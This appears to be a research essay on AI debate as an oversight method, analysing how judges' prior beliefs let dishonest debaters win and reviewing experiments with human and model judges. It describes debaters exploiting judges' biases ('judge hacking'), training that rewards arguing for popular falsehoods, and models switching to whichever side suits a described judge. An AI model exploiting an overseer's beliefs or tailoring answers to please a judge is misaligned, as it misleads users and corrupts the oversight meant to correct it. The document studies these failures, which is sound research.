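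She also needs some idea of where her confidence came from. Kelly describes a common pattern in which someone picks up a view early in life, perhaps from her parents, and later holds it for different and better reasons. How she came to the view still matters, because she may have collected such good reasons by spending years examining the other side's arguments more closely than her own side's. If she now thinks her original reasons were weak, she should be even more suspicious, and the 90% confidence she brings to a new study may already be too high.

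A flaw that a reader finds in one study should count against every study that shares it. If she rejects a comparison of neighbouring states because they differ in more than their laws, the same objection applies to every study with that design, including those she accepted years ago because she liked the result. If she would never apply the objection to studies that support her own side, it is probably not a good one.

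A reader's search for flaws is a fair test only if she moves towards the unwelcome conclusion when she finds none, as the reader whose confidence fell from 72% to 63% did. If she has checked one side more than the other, she should assume that the side she checked less contains mistakes she hasn't found.

These conditions are fairly demanding, and they fit a person who reads about many subjects and has little time for any of them. A juror, by contrast, has heard both sides of a single case and has to compare them. Examining only one side's argument closely saves her little time, and someone else suffers the consequences if she misses a flaw in the other side's.

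## What happens when a dishonest AI debater argues for what the judge already believes?

A judge in an AI debate is in much the same position as a juror. Irving and colleagues, who proposed this kind of debate, said its usefulness depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They added that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

The idea behind debate is that a liar has to keep the lie consistent with everything else the judge can check. In a game that Irving and colleagues played informally, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. One player tells the truth about the animal, the other lies, and each can reveal a single pixel. Suppose the honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green, and says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would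 also leave some green above or below the spot. The dispute narrows to one pixel, which the judge can look at. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game against someone who knew how to play.

The hope was that, if lying is harder in general, AI debaters trained against each other would reach a Nash equilibrium in which both told the truth as convincingly as possible. In a Nash equilibrium, neither debater can win more often by changing only its own strategy.

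### What the premise assumes of the judge

The judge in the photograph game has no opinion about whether the hidden animal is a cat or a dog, so she has no reason to resist either player. Irving and colleagues' theoretical argument also avoids the problem of opinions, because it replaces the human judge with a simple algorithm. They proved that optimal debaters could then settle questions far harder than the algorithm could answer by itself. But the proof uses an algorithm suited to each problem, so it doesn't show that any particular person is a good enough judge.

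Irving and colleagues themselves asked whether a debater can change the judge's mind when the other debater opens with a false statement she already believes. A debate follows a single line of argument down to a point on which the debaters disagree, but the judge's mistake may lie elsewhere, in a premise that both debaters accept and she doesn't. Irving and colleagues called this problem "belief bias", using the term more broadly than Edwards and Smith did.

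For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) includes a question about a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000. The debaters argue about whether it was on a commercial flight or on a test flight that showed such aircraft were not feasible. The aircraft was a Concorde on a commercial flight, but a judge who thinks supersonic airliners never went into service will find the test flight much more plausible. The honest debater may describe the passengers and the airline, but the judge will doubt each detail because it presupposes that airlines flew these planes.

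The honest debater also has to know what the judge has got wrong. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe an informal debate between two experts on a question in theoretical computer science. The layperson watching picked the liar because they misunderstood the question. The honest expert could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but did not notice it. In a second debate, on a different question, the judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater.

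The premise also assumes that the dishonest debater believes its answer is false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that lying means asserting something one believes to be false. A debater that believes the false answer might argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the true one. If the judge shares that belief, neither will notice anything odd about the case for the false answer.

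### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no experiment has measured them. Suppose the judge thinks it 70% likely that the aircraft was on a test flight, or odds of 7 to 3. Each debater makes a case. A case she accepts multiplies the odds by three in favour of its side, and a case she discounts leaves them unchanged.

The judge discounts the dishonest case if she finds its flaw, which she does with probability 0.2 because the case supports what she already believes. The honest case goes against her belief, so with probability 0.3 she wrongly discounts it over a spurious objection. We assume these two events are independent.

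| | She accepts the honest case (0.7) | She wrongly discounts the honest case (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| She misses the flaw in the dishonest case (0.8) | 7 to 3 for the test flight: wrong (56%) | 7 to 1 for the test flight: wrong (24%) |
| She finds the flaw in the dishonest case (0.2) | 9 to 7 for the commercial flight: right (14%) | 7 to 3 for the test flight: wrong (6%) |

The judge reaches the right answer only if she both finds the flaw in the dishonest case and accepts the honest one, which happens 14% of the time. If she accepts both cases or discounts both, they cancel out and she keeps her prior belief.

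Now suppose her view is true. The dishonest case is then the uncongenial one, so she finds its flaw with probability 0.6, and she wrongly discounts the congenial honest case with probability only 0.1. She goes wrong only if she misses the flaw and discounts the honest case, which happens 4% of the time, so she is right 96% of the time.

We can compare her with a second judge who has the same prior belief but checks both sides equally carefully. This judge finds a flaw with probability 0.4 and wrongly discounts a sound case with probability 0.2. A third judge checks the same way but has no prior belief, and tosses a coin when the two cases cancel out.

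| Chance of the right verdict | Prior belief is false | Prior belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief, uneven checking | 14% | 96% |
| Prior belief, even checking | 32% | 88% |
| No prior belief, even checking | 60% | 60% |

When the judge starts out wrong, her prior belief reduces her accuracy more than her uneven checking does. The prior belief lowers her chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 32%, and uneven checking lowers it further to 14%.

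This doesn't make her less accurate overall. If 70% of the views she holds with this confidence are true, she will be right in 71.4% of debates, compared with 71.2% for the judge who checks evenly. Both figures are barely better than the 70% she would score without any debate. Uneven checking mainly shifts her errors towards questions she already had wrong, which are the ones where she most needs the debate to correct her.

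She also can't fix this by weighing the results of her checks more carefully. Suppose she knows her own error rates and has found no fault in either case. Her confidence should then fall from 70% to 60%, because she would have been quite likely to find a flaw in the uncongenial case if it had one. But 60% still favours the test flight. The other three combinations of results also change her confidence but never her verdict. She doesn't know that the dishonest case has a flaw.

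#### How much depends on the numbers

The assumption of independence matters little here. A careful judge might be more likely both to find the flaw and to accept the honest case, but she finds the flaw only 20% of the time, so she can't be right more often than that.

The real error rates are less certain. In Keller and colleagues' largest sample, participants with strong views rejected 40% of invalid political syllogisms for their own side and 26% of valid ones for the other. If we use these figures in place of 0.2 and 0.3, a judge with a false belief has a 30% chance of being right (0.40 × 0.74), and a judge with a true belief has a chance of about 95%. The gap is a bit narrower than in the invented example but still very wide. However, people who reject a syllogism haven't necessarily found its flaw, and a capable AI system would probably hide a flaw better than an experimenter who writes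 one for people to spot.

The strength of the prior belief matters much more. If the judge starts out 80% sure of the false answer, her odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. Even if she finds the flaw and accepts the honest case, those odds fall only to 4 to 3, and she still chooses the false answer. In this model, a judge who starts out more than 75% sure never changes her verdict, however fairly she checks.

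### What a rebuttal can add

So far the debaters have only made their opening cases. The honest debater is there to show the judge the flaw she missed, for instance that the dishonest case relies on a statement falsely attributed to the manufacturer.

Suppose she accepts this rebuttal half the time. She finds the flaw by herself with probability 0.2, so the rebuttal matters only in the other 80% of debates. She therefore discounts the dishonest case with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. She must also accept the honest case, which she does with probability 0.7, so her chance of being right is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If she accepts only a tenth of the rebuttals, her chance is 0.28 × 0.7, or about 20%.

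The judge may well accept few of the honest debater's rebuttals, because they attack a case she likes. If Edwards and Smith are right about how people respond to arguments they dislike, she will search her memory for objections. For example, when the honest debater says that the manufacturer never made the statement, the judge may wonder whether a company would admit to a failed test. The dishonest debater can then raise the same objection, which she will find easy to accept.

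The dishonest debater can also raise spurious objections to the honest case, and these fit what the judge already believes. The next table includes them, on the assumption that she judges each rebuttal independently.

| | She accepts no spurious rebuttals | She accepts 20% of them | She accepts 50% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts 50% of valid rebuttals | 42% | 34% | 21% |
| She accepts 10% of valid rebuttals | 20% | 16% | 10% |

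In the bottom right cell, the judge is right less often after the rebuttals than after the opening cases alone, when she was right 14% of the time. If she accepts a tenth of valid rebuttals, this happens whenever she accepts more than about 29% of spurious ones. Here, Irving and colleagues' premise means roughly that valid rebuttals must persuade her sufficiently more often than spurious ones do. Disconfirmation bias makes this harder to satisfy when she believes the dishonest answer, because it leads her to accept fewer valid rebuttals and more spurious ones.

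One of the rules of debate could make the problem worse. Irving and colleagues proposed that a debater should win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's points, because a short debate can't cover everything. They worried that the judge might still believe a debater's emotionally convincing point after the opponent showed that a weaker one was misleading. A biased judge could also apply the rule unevenly, overlooking a fabricated quotation in the case she likes but ruling against the other side over a wrong date.

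Some rebuttals will probably succeed anyway. A rebuttal can be much more specific than an argument for the opposite conclusion, and the judge may be able to check it without giving up her belief about supersonic aircraft. It can also lead her to do checks she would otherwise have skipped. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an AI judge that had to decide whether a program solved a coding problem. Without an opposing debater, the judge worked through the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted the faulty program. After reading a critic's objection, it devised a test that neither debater had run and rejected the program. But this judge had no opinion to defend, and anyone can rerun a test. A judge with a strong view about a historical question has fewer ways to confirm for herself that an objection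 is correct.

### Why consultancy has no rebuttal

In a consultancy, the judge can question only one AI system. Carro and colleagues use this setup as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody in a consultancy has an incentive to show the judge a flaw she has missed. She has to think of the awkward questions herself, and she is unlikely to look for any when the case fits what she already believes.

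With the numbers from the worked example, a judge who believes the false answer is always wrong after hearing a dishonest consultant. Even if she finds the flaw, she has heard no argument for the true answer, so she keeps her prior belief. If the consultant is honest, she accepts the true answer unless she wrongly discounts the argument for it, so she is right 70% of the time. If a coin toss decides which answer the consultant argues for, she is right 35% of the time.

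This is better than the 14% she achieves in a debate without rebuttals, because in half of the consultancies nobody argues for her mistaken view. Even if she accepts no spurious rebuttals, debate does better than consultancy for this judge only if she accepts more than about 38% of valid ones.

If the consultant can instead choose which answer to argue for and is rewarded whenever the judge agrees, arguing for what the judge already believes succeeds every time, whereas arguing for the other answer succeeds at most 70% of the time. A better consultant will also be better at finding out what the judge believes. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a LessWrong post about a simplified image game, reports a similar pattern. With the judge held fixed, accuracy under consultancy fell as the agents became more capable, while accuracy under debate stayed level. However, debate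 barely did better than combining the same judge's verdicts on several random glimpses of the image. The post concludes that the opponent seemed mostly to limit exploitation of the judge rather than help the judge reason further.

### From verdicts to training

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. The winner of each debate gets a reward, so over many debates the system learns to give the answers that win. After training, developers can use the system's answers without running debates. A user who asks about the crash would then see only an answer, with nobody to rebut it. If the verdicts in training favoured the test flight, she would probably get that answer.

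Training can work even when judges make many careless mistakes. Suppose each judge misreads some debates at random but is right 70% of the time. The honest debater wins 70% of debates on average, so training rewards honesty, and more verdicts make that advantage clearer. But if every judge shares the false belief in the worked example, the honest debater wins 14% of the time. After 10,000 verdicts, the estimate of that win rate is extremely precise, and the system has learned very reliably to argue for the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues make the same point about learning directly from human answers, where a system can improve on its training data only by removing unsystematic errors.

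The debaters also don't need to know which of the judges' beliefs are false. Suppose the judges have a view on every question and are right 70% of the time. With the probabilities from the worked example, a debater that always argues for the truth wins 71% of its debates against an opponent arguing for the other answer. A debater that always argues for what the judge believes wins 93%, and it would still win 82% if judges checked both sides evenly.

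This affects the equilibrium that Irving and colleagues hoped for. They allowed both debaters to argue for the same answer, so that neither would have to lie. But both could also give the popular false answer, each winning about half the time. A debater that switched to the truth would win 14% of the time, or 42% if judges accepted half of its rebuttals, so it has no reason to switch. Switching would help only if judges accepted more than about 64% of valid rebuttals and no spurious ones. AI systems may also choose answers to suit the judge without any training in debate. When Carro and colleagues told models about a judge whose views conflicted with their own, the models tended to choose the judge's side.

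People can't judge millions of debates, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of them. They proposed checking this model by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same debates. A model that had perfectly learned the judges' bias would pass this check, because its verdicts would match theirs.

#### Which beliefs are most dangerous?

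Disconfirmation bias may harm training less on polarised issues than on questions where almost everyone is wrong. If half the judges believe the false answer and half believe the true one, the honest debater wins 14% of debates judged by the first group and 96% of those judged by the second. That is 55% overall, so training still slightly rewards telling the truth.

In the worked example, lying wins more often than honesty when more than 56% of the judges hold the false belief. If the judges checked evenly, the threshold would be 68%. So on a question where 60% of judges are mistaken, uneven checking alone would make a system learn the wrong answer.

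Psychologists usually study issues that split people roughly evenly, such as abortion. The most worrying beliefs for AI training are ones that nearly all judges share, such as a common misconception about physics or an outdated medical rule. Because almost nobody disagrees, the judges and developers may not realise that there is anything to check.

#### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote of several judges is more reliable than using one if each is right more than half the time and they make mistakes independently. If each judge is right 59% of the time, a majority of nine will be right about 71% of the time. But Irving and Askell note that majority voting can make weakly bad judgements worse. If each judge is right 42% of the time, a majority of nine will be right only 31% of the time. With three judges who are each right 14% of the time, the majority will be right only 5% of the time.

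Carro and colleagues describe a more recent paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. "Judge hacking" means exploiting a judge's beliefs and biases to win. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk, but that a larger jury does not help if its members share the same bias. They also report that the cognitive science research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggests using more than one judge.

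Diversity helps in the worked example only if it changes what most of the panel believes. Suppose three judges vote, and each checks arguments they dislike more closely than arguments they like. If one of them believes the false answer and two believe the true one, the majority is right 93% of the time. If two believe the false answer, it is right 25% of the time. Choosing judges from different countries and professions may not help, because all three could still think that supersonic airliners never flew.

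Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a debate protocol has to hold up against the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, so good average performance isn't enough. The first experiment by Irving and colleagues shows on a small scale how a protocol can do well on average and still fail in some cases. Two agents saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw only those pixels. Shown six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59% of the time. When one agent argued for the true digit and the other had to commit to a false one in advance, accuracy rose to 89%.

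But the lies that succeeded were concentrated on two digits. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9, while the judge's ordinary errors were more evenly spread. Irving and colleagues thought the rules were probably responsible. The agents could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest agent could not prove that a digit was not an 8 by showing a blank space where an 8 has a line. A human judge who rejects a certain kind of evidence limits the honest debater in a similar way, and training would lead the dishonest debater to the questions where this matters.

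### Replies to the concern

Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies the judge's abilities and weaknesses. A judge who is biased but adjusts when an opponent points out the bias could reach unbiased verdicts. One with too much confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear why it is wrong, and the best strategy would then be malicious. They expect a threshold of judging ability above which debate works and below which it fails, but call this an intuition and say the threshold might differ greatly between questions. It does in the worked example, where it depends on how sure the judge is of a false answer.

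The most hopeful reply is that debaters can influence the bias itself. Before discussing the crash, an honest debater could present evidence that supersonic airliners existed, or warn the judge that her first impression is a common mistake. Irving and colleagues expected good debaters to use such strategies, but a dishonest debater could also tell her that her first impression is right. Irving and colleagues concluded that debaters' influence on belief bias would help if reducing the bias is easier than increasing it, and do harm otherwise.

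Another reply is to restrict what debaters may say, so that less depends on the judge's opinions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instructs one AI judge of mathematical solutions to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that cites an advanced result without proving it. This is a sensible defence against invented theorems, but well-known facts need no proof, and the judge decides what counts as well known. A false statement that the judge believes could therefore pass as common knowledge.

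Developers could also decline to use debate on questions that people judge badly. Irving and Askell say the "most powerful intervention" is to give up on such questions, and think that refusing to answer is usually safe. They also point out that developers, unlike psychologists studying everyday life, can train judges or replace them. Both measures work best when developers know the answers and can see which judges get them wrong. Debate is meant for questions whose answers developers don't know, so they would have to assume that people who judge well when the answers are known also judge well when they aren't.

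Developers can spot some warning signs without knowing the correct answers. Irving and colleagues proposed asking for the judge's opinion at several points in a debate to see whether it settles, because they worried about judges who swing back and forth until the end. A judge who never changes her mind would pass this test, so developers would also have to compare her verdicts with her prior beliefs. In the worked example, her verdict matches her prior belief in 93% of debates, compared with 82% for a judge who checks arguments evenly. A high figure could also mean that she is usually right to begin with, but either way, the debates are changing very few of her verdicts.

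## What have experiments with AI debates and opinionated judges found?

In most early experiments with AI debate, the judges had no opinion to defend, and debate helped them mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Two later studies recruited people with opinions, recorded those opinions, and then had them judge arguments from AI systems.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 because people hold strong views on the subject and the claims can be checked. Through the recruitment site Prolific, they surveyed 650 people in the United States about where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work. They kept 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The 121 claims came from a collection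 that other researchers had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19, and another was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In a consultancy, one copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time, and the judge questioned it. The AI systems could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false answer, but the judges couldn't open the pages. Afterwards the judges answered again. The results cover 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

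Carro and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which people would have weaker opinions. Their questions covered ten areas of science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, images of black holes and the possibility of organisms built from mirror-image molecules. People first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft, which showed whether their general view of the topic was correct. They then chose between two specific statements, gave their confidence, and either read a debate or questioned a consultant. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, played the debaters and the consultant. Of the 507 people in all the experiments, 92 read a debate alone and then answered the same question again, and 80 did the same with a consultant.

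Each debater's argument had to be consistent with one of the two general statements, so the dishonest argument always fitted the false one. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, the honest debater says that Concorde was already flying passengers and that a ban on supersonic flights kept it off profitable American routes. The dishonest debater says that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist, and that the government simply gave up on failed research.

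### Accuracy before and after

The table shows the percentage of right answers that judges gave before and after each protocol.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Science topics, all judges | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.25 | 48.75 |
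| True general view | 61.7 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| False general view | 20.0 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 |

In both studies, judges as a whole became more accurate after a debate and slightly less accurate after a consultancy. On the COVID-19 claims, final accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). On the science topics, the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the small fall after consultancy was not.

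Both comparisons are confounded. Rahman and colleagues ran all the consultancies first, then invited back 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained themselves best. These judges had also already practised the task. Their first answers were hardly more accurate than those in the consultancies (63.2% against 61.4%), so they probably didn't know more about COVID-19, but they may well have been better at weighing arguments. This could account for part of the ten-point difference.

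The science study avoids this problem because each person took part only once, but it is small. Its judges did worse than chance before the debate, and afterwards 53 of the 92 were right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by seven points. They report that debate helped mainstream judges more, by 15.2 points against 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare accuracy after a debate with accuracy after a consultancy. The figures differ because mainstream judges got worse with a consultant and sceptics got better, and even this contrast between the groups could be chance (p = 0.13). The study therefore gives no good reason to think that sceptics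 benefit less from a debate.

### Judges who started out wrong

Before the debates, sceptics were only slightly less accurate than mainstream judges, at 62.0% against 64.2%. Many of the claims have no obvious connection with the beliefs that divided the groups. One is that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, and a person can distrust vaccines without having any view on that.

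Grouping judges by their first answer to the question itself is a better way to see what happens to those who believe the false answer. Both teams report enough percentages to calculate the results this way.

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |
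| Science topics, debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Science topics, consultancy | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |

In both studies, debate's whole advantage over consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for a randomly chosen side, came from judges who were right to begin with and stayed right. This is useful, since an oversight method that talks people out of true beliefs would be worse than nothing. But the hope is that debate will also correct judges who believe the false answer, and it did so no more often than consultancy.

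The average for consultancy combines honest and dishonest consultants, whose results differ widely, and debate falls between the two. On the COVID-19 claims, 75% of judges who started out mistaken ended up right after an honest consultancy, 45% after a debate and 19% after a dishonest consultancy. Among judges who started out right, 90% were still right after an honest consultancy, 85% after a debate and 49% after a dishonest consultancy. Debate was therefore nearly as good as an honest consultancy for judges who started out right, but much worse for those who started out mistaken. The 45% of mistaken judges corrected by debate is slightly above the best case in the previous section's worked example, in which judges accepted half of the valid rebuttals and no spurious ones.

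Debate might correct more mistaken judges if debaters exposed more flaws in their opponents' arguments. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the tactics in each session and counted a tactic only if both models found it. Debaters presented conflicting evidence on about two thirds of claims but pointed out an inconsistency or fallacy on only 7% or 8%. The debaters in these experiments were general-purpose models that had been told to win but not trained to find weak points in an opponent's case.

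#### A false view of the whole topic

On the science topics, a person's general view did predict their first answer. Those with a false general view were right only 20.0% of the time before the debate. They improved more than any other group, to 44.4%, though this was still below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 45, 13 moved to the right answer and two moved away from it. A shift this lopsided would rarely happen by chance (p is about 0.007), but it is not significant once Carro and colleagues correct for the many tests they ran (p = 0.163).

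Of the 36 people who held a false view of the whole topic, 13 changed to the right answer. The proportion was nearly the same among those who had the general picture right but had chosen the wrong specific statement, 6 of 18. If a false view of the whole topic made people resist correction, the first group should have changed less often, but these groups are far too small to rule out a difference.

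Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes the underlying view or only the answer to one question. Another 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. Someone who had read about American policy in the 1970s might then be asked about the crash in 2000. Among those with a false general view, 31.3% had been right about the first claim and 47.9% were right about the second. Overall, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. This suggests that part of the effect carries over, but 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the two questions may not have been equally hard.

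### When the consultant agrees with the judge

A consultancy shows how judges respond to a single case with no opposing one. Rahman and colleagues split the results by whether the consultant argued for the judge's first answer and whether that answer was true. The table shows how often the judge ended up agreeing with the consultant, with the number of sessions in brackets.

| | Consultant argues for the true answer | Consultant argues for the false answer |
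|---|---|---|
| Judge already agrees | 90% (135) | 81% (90) |
| Judge disagrees at first | 75% (83) | 51% (140) |

When a dishonest consultant argued for a false answer that judges already believed, 81% of them kept it. The other 19% switched to the correct answer, although nobody had argued for it. Their own questions may have exposed a weakness in the consultant's argument, or they may have been guessing at first and guessed differently the second time. The study had no control group that answered twice without hearing any argument, which would have shown how much of the switching was due to guessing.

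Dishonest consultants also persuaded half of the judges whose first answer was right. Judges gave up their first answer in 60% of the sessions in which the consultant argued against it. This suggests that persuasion was more common than resistance, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with a judge's initial belief often triggers resistance. People with strong views rarely changed their minds in the experiments on capital punishment and gun control, so most judges were probably not strongly committed to their first answers.

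The table also allows a rough test of whether judges detect falsehood better in cases they dislike. Judges accepted honest cases more often than dishonest ones by nine percentage points when they agreed with the consultant and by 24 points when they disagreed. On the bell-curve measure that psychologists use for syllogisms, honest and dishonest cases were about 0.38 standard deviations apart when judges agreed and 0.65 when they disagreed. Extra scrutiny that finds real errors would produce this difference, but the difference is only about as large as its margin of error.

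Another, simpler explanation is that judges who start out right may know more about the claim than judges who start out wrong, and so hold their answer more firmly. They would then keep it more often whether the consultant agreed or disagreed with them. This would widen the gap between honest and dishonest cases in both rows of the table, even if judges examined all the arguments equally closely.

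Mainstream judges ended up on the consultant's side more often than sceptics in all four situations. The difference was largest among judges who started out right and then met a dishonest consultant, where about 61% of mainstream judges gave up the true answer, compared with 39% of sceptics. So the group that trusted official science also seems to have trusted an AI system that cited sources, even when it was wrong. A general habit of trusting or distrusting advisers could explain why consultancy harmed one group and not the other, but this habit is different from disconfirmation bias.

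### Confidence

On the science topics, people with a false general view became more confident after consultancies, going from 57 to 74 out of 100, while their accuracy fell from 37.5% to 34.4%. If they had become less confident, developers could have given their verdicts less weight. After a debate, people with a false general view were less overconfident, with confidence of 70 out of 100 and accuracy of 44.4%.

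Rahman and colleagues found much the same on COVID-19. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after gained 20 points of confidence after a consultancy and about 10 after a debate. They compared confidence with accuracy overall using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored about 0.27 before either protocol, slightly worse than if they had always said 50%. Debate improved the score to 0.231 and consultancy worsened it to 0.335.

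After a debate, confident verdicts are somewhat more likely to be right. Carro and colleagues combined the people who read debates alone with those who went on to discuss them, and found that 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of verdicts given with a confidence of 75 or more. They don't report this separately for people with a false general view, whose confident verdicts would be the most dangerous.

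### AI models as judges

Since AI models would probably do most of the judging in training, both teams also tried to give model judges prior beliefs, and got quite different results.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of each human judge, including age, education, politics and answers to the COVID-19 questions, and asked it to judge the same claims as that person would. After debates, these model judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had read the description too and 77.3% when they hadn't. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a description 69.8%. Rahman and colleagues think this suggests that models given such descriptions could help supervise other AI systems.

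The models playing characters probably did not judge as the real people did. If they had, they would have made the same mistakes and been right about 70% of the time, not 78%. A model that is right 78% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time will agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes are unrelated (0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.30). In debates, the models in character agreed with their human counterparts on 66.1% of claims, about 5 points more than unrelated mistakes would produce. GPT-4o without a character agreed with them on 67.9%, about 10 points more than the 58% expected from unrelated mistakes. This suggests that the description made the model more accurate without making it more like the person described.

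The same experiment gives some evidence on whether debaters can exploit what they know about a judge. The instructions told debaters to use the judge's character to their advantage, and the judges did no worse. But the honest and dishonest debaters had the same information, and the judge was a model playing a role. In both human studies, the debaters knew nothing about the judge's beliefs, so nobody has yet tested the more worrying case, in which debaters know a human judge's beliefs and try to exploit them.

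#### Opposite movements behind a flat average

Carro and colleagues needed mistaken judges, but models already answer most questions on their science topics correctly. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before the debate. The researchers therefore put either the true or the false general statement into the model's instructions as its prior belief. The table gives the accuracy of five models before and after reading debates, in per cent.

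| Judge | True belief: before | True belief: after | False belief: before | False belief: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 | 93.4 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 | 99.5 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 94.9 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 | 100.0 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.5 | 20.2 |

With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose 13 points when it held the true belief and fell 11 points when it held the false one, so its average barely changed, from 51.5% to 52.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 shows the same pattern more weakly. Its average went from 52.3% to 50.8%, while its accuracy with the false belief fell from 13.13% to 8.08%. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate with either belief, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.54% to 20.2%.

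The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance on its own (p = 0.13), but the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the false belief are very unlikely to be (p < 0.001 for each). Claude's shift was larger when Carro and colleagues asked it afterwards about a different claim on the same topic. Its figure went from 14.7% to 5.6% with the false belief and from 88.9% to 96.5% with the true one. Claude also moved in the same direction when it read debates as one member of a panel, before any discussion.

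GPT-5.2 and Claude read the same debates and ended up further apart, as judges with a severe disconfirmation bias might. But the instructions may explain this better than any bias. Carro and colleagues told the models to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and to use only that belief and the arguments, but also to revise the belief if the arguments were strong enough. How open-minded a model looks will therefore depend on whether it gives more weight to keeping the assigned perspective or to revising the belief. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mixed results may come from this conflict.

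The effect of consultancy on Claude supports the idea that it was following cues. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false belief, apparently because it moved towards whatever the lone consultant argued for. People with a false general view, by contrast, gained 24 points from debates and nothing from consultancies. Debates changed the accuracy of models with a false belief by between −11 and +17 points.

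Smaller models are also swayed by the order of the arguments, a weakness unrelated to belief. With no assigned view, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true answer came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A developer who saw such a judge reject a sound case might blame its beliefs when the cause was the order of the arguments.

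Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so the results don't show how people with strong views on global warming would judge a debate. A dishonest consultant sharply lowered the models' accuracy on these claims too, and debate produced steadier results. However, about 80% of the claims were true, so a model inclined to say "true" would do well without following the argument.

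### Debaters that choose the judge's side

In all these experiments, researchers assigned each debater a side. Debaters who can choose may take the side the judge already favours. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested this with moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no agreed right answer.

The researchers first asked four models, GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for their own views on 300 questions. They kept the 145 on which rewording the question did not change any model's answer. For each question, they described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's view and asked the model which side it would like to defend. A model that had put doing one's duty above retribution, for example, faced a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. All four models often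 switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely switched when the question didn't describe a judge.

The models did this with or without an opponent, so the prospect of having their arguments attacked did not reliably keep them to their own view. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often before acting as consultants, who face no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often before debates.

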